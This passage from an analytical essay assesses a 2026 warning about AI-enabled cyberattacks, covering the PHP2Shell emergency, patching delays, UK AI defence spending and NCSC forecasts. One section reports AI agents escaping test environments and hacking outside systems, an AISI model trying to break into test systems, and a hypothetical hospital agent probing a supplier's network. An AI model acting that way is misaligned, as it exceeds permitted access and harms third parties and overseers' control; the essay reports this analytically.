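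There is some evidence of a more serious attack. On 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government. A firewall controls the traffic in and out of a network, so an intruder who takes one over can often get much further into that network. If the report is right, the flaws caused real damage, but to a few chosen targets, not websites in general.

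| Date in October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | The PHP project reserved public reference numbers for the two flaws |
| 17 | Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them |
| 20 | OffSeq recorded its first attempt, about 16 hours before the fixes |
| 21 | The PHP team released the fixes |
| 26 | CISA added both flaws to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use |
| 28 | GreyNoise recorded its first successes; Corvin reported the breach of the US network |

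By 3 December people still disagreed about how serious "Black October", as some were calling it, had been. Irei asked whether it was a real emergency or whether the security industry had overreacted to PHP2Shell and other flaws found by AI. Both may be partly true. Closing a site for a few hours was reasonable when nobody knew how many attackers had a working exploit, and the patching may explain why so few attacks succeeded.

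None of these accounts shows attackers using AI against PHP. How the attacker of 17 October knew about the flaws is also unclear. They may have seen leaked details, or they may have found a flaw independently, which would be much better evidence of attackers' own abilities. On current evidence, AI contributed most clearly to the emergency through the audit that exposed the flaws. Attacks followed from that discovery, so AI did cause them in a sense, but not in the way the agencies meant when they wrote that AI helps malicious actors.

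### Which assumptions failed?

The PHP emergency is better evidence for the planning reading, because it contradicted some common assumptions. Before the warning, the median organisation took 43 days to patch a flaw fully once attackers were known to be using it, according to Verizon figures that the FBI discussed. An organisation that took 43 days to apply the PHP fixes would have finished on 3 December, the date of Irei's postmortem. It would have been exposed throughout the emergency and for more than a month afterwards.

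The emergency showed that an organisation cannot count on having any safe period, which attackers' speed in March should already have made clear. It did not prove that waiting six weeks leads to a break-in. Few attacks seem to have succeeded, so many organisations that waited that long probably escaped.

Old software was another weak point. The PHP team released fixes for four recent versions. OffSeq lists adapted fixes for three older ones, but none for versions before 7.4, which also had the flaws. Arghire noted that many servers run outdated versions. The owners of these servers may have assumed that decade-old code was unlikely to contain a serious undiscovered flaw, but AI-assisted audits make that assumption much less safe.

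Emergency deadlines have limits too, because they help only if they start early enough. CISA had cut the time US officials have to deal with serious vulnerabilities to three days, but it did not list the PHP flaws as under attack until 26 October. If the three days ran from that listing, an office could have waited until 29 October, 12 days after Amazon saw the first attempt, and still met the deadline.

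December's disclosures about cryptography support the planning reading more strongly than anything in the PHP emergency does. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement of their encryption, which showed that they had been relying on an assumption that failed less than six months after the warning.

### AI agents that attacked outside systems

AI agents, models that carry out tasks largely on their own, also attacked real systems in 2026 without a criminal directing them. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In a similar case at AISI, a model tried to break into the institute's test systems.

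These incidents do not support the attack reading. The June signatories warned about "malicious actors" and adversaries who choose a victim and want to steal, spy or extort. The testers wanted to measure a model's ability and did not intend to harm anyone outside the test. They could also stop the model when they noticed what it was doing, whereas a criminal would have no reason to stop it.

A company may not care much about the difference if an agent breaks into its systems. The incidents are also relevant to the capability reading, because they show that models could cause trouble outside the purpose-built networks where researchers usually test them. They also point to a risk that the statement barely mentioned when it encouraged organisations to use AI in defence. A hospital could install an agent to look for flaws in its own network and find that the agent had also probed a supplier's.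 In that case, limiting what the agent can reach would matter more than keeping criminals out.

### Did AI transform defence?

The agencies predicted that AI would fundamentally transform defence as well as attack, and it may already have done so for finding flaws. Horne said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. He said AI had enabled people to find and fix flaws faster than ever.

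The Linux figure probably overstates the danger, because the project's maintainers assign vulnerability numbers even to bugs that an attacker may never be able to use. Horne also gave no comparable figure for the previous year. These totals don't show how much came from Project Glasswing, from OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, or from models that anyone could use.

The British government also searched its own systems for security problems. Martin reports that officials planned Project DROMOS as a four-week pilot, then extended it to live government systems, where it found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical. The project may have grown out of the trial that the Government Cyber Coordination Centre described in June. A larger project is likely to face the same shortage of staff to check what the models find.

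Finding flaws faster also gives customers more fixes to install. A hospital that used to install ten urgent fixes a month may now have 50, with no more staff and no more nights when it can switch off its systems. Attackers can work out a flaw by studying its fix, so the extra fixes protect organisations that install them quickly but can make slower ones less safe, at least for a while.

Patching had not sped up nearly as clearly as discovery. The NCSC found that even state-linked hackers often got in because victims had not installed available fixes quickly enough. In the PHP emergency, people updated their servers unusually fast, but only because of worldwide publicity and the closure of well-known websites. Few of the thousands of other fixes released each year will get that much attention.

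Britain's larger AI defence programmes were still at an early stage in November:

- **NERV Centre:** a new £70 million centre that is due to use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.
- **Cyber Shield:** a national network of AI agents, with £60 million for its first phase, which will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes the eventual aim as "agentic detection, analysis and response".

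Together, the announced measures cost £130 million, less than 1% of the estimated £14.7 billion that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations each year, according to government research. The comparison is crude because a small programme can prevent large losses. The announcements show what is planned but are not yet evidence of results.

Kelly (2026), in *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*, reported on 17 November that a House of Lords committee had criticised the UK's cyber preparations and that MPs thought the country was unprepared for future threats. Both judgments concern preparation in general, so they would stand even if AI had made no difference. But they suggest that any transformation of cyber defences had not spread far beyond the organisations that write software.

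The NCSC remained optimistic about the long run, arguing that defenders would keep a "structural advantage" because they own or run the systems under attack. They can monitor those systems, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. This is a good argument for a bank with a large security team, but a weaker one for a small clinic that cannot alter its scanner's software without the manufacturer's help. The agency acknowledged that the advantage "is not a given" and would take investment and discipline.

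### Did the agencies repeat the forecast?

Horne came close to repeating the warning on 3 November, when he called an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents "a real prospect" for the coming months (quoted in Woollacott, 2026, *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*). He again said the cause would be old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit at scale, not new methods of attack.

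Horne's statement is clearer than the June forecast in one respect, because he specified an outcome that people can count. It is also more cautious, because he spoke only of "a real prospect", whereas the June signatories wrote without qualification that the timeline "is months". The British government's probability scale defines "likely" as roughly 55% to 75% and "highly likely" as roughly 80% to 90%, but it doesn't include "a real prospect", so a reader could take the phrase to mean 30% or 70%.

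In November, more than four months after the June statement, Horne also said the rise in attacks was still months away. For anyone who had understood the statement as a prediction of worse attacks "within months", this moved the expected date back. The forecast had not quite failed, because the statement did not clearly predict more attacks and a fair deadline of 12 months had not passed. But if British officials make the same prediction next June, it will be much harder to take seriously.

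The NCSC gave a later date for the most serious attacks. Constantin reports that the agency thought it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's data or systems and demand payment to release them. The agency also thought it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would by then "routinely use AI cyber" to pursue their aims. "By 2028" could mean the start of that year, 14 months after the review, or the end of it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) used "within two years" in its headline, which suggests the end of the year.

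In his June lecture, Horne had already called large-scale AI attacks on old technology likely by 2028, Computer Weekly reported. The two predictions are about different events, so the change from "likely" to "highly likely" does not mean he had become more confident. His dates for the worst attacks stayed the same, and were still later than the "months" in the joint statement. The simplest explanation for the gap is that British officials expect ordinary incidents to increase first and attacks on infrastructure to follow.

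### Why the number of attacks cannot settle the question

If incidents double by the spring, as Horne predicts, AI would be an obvious explanation, but political events could also be the cause. In March, after American and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, the NCSC warned that British organisations faced a higher risk of indirect cyber threats. Most of the nationally significant incidents it was handling in April came directly or indirectly from states, which attack more when they have more reason to. A war or a change of policy in Moscow could double the number of incidents even if the attackers used the same tools as in 2024.

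Better detection can also raise the number of reported intrusions. The NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations in a year to signs that someone might have broken into their systems. If AI helps defenders notice more intrusions, they will report more of them even as security improves.

A winter with no reported increase in attacks would be just as ambiguous. Attackers who had found valuable flaws with AI might save them for a crisis, and spies often remain in a network for months before anyone notices. Patching might also have stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. These explanations should carry only limited weight, however, because someone who believes the warning could use them to dismiss any disappointing figure. If even the most exposed and worst-prepared organisations see no increase by June 2027, successful patching elsewhere will not explain why.

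Evidence from individual attacks would be more useful than national totals. Investigators can sometimes recover an attacker's files, as OALABS Research did with the hacker who used Claude and GPT-5.2. AI companies can also search their own records for misuse, but those records do not cover open-weight models such as GLM-5.3. As attackers move to such models, AI's role in attacks will become harder to prove, even if that role is growing.
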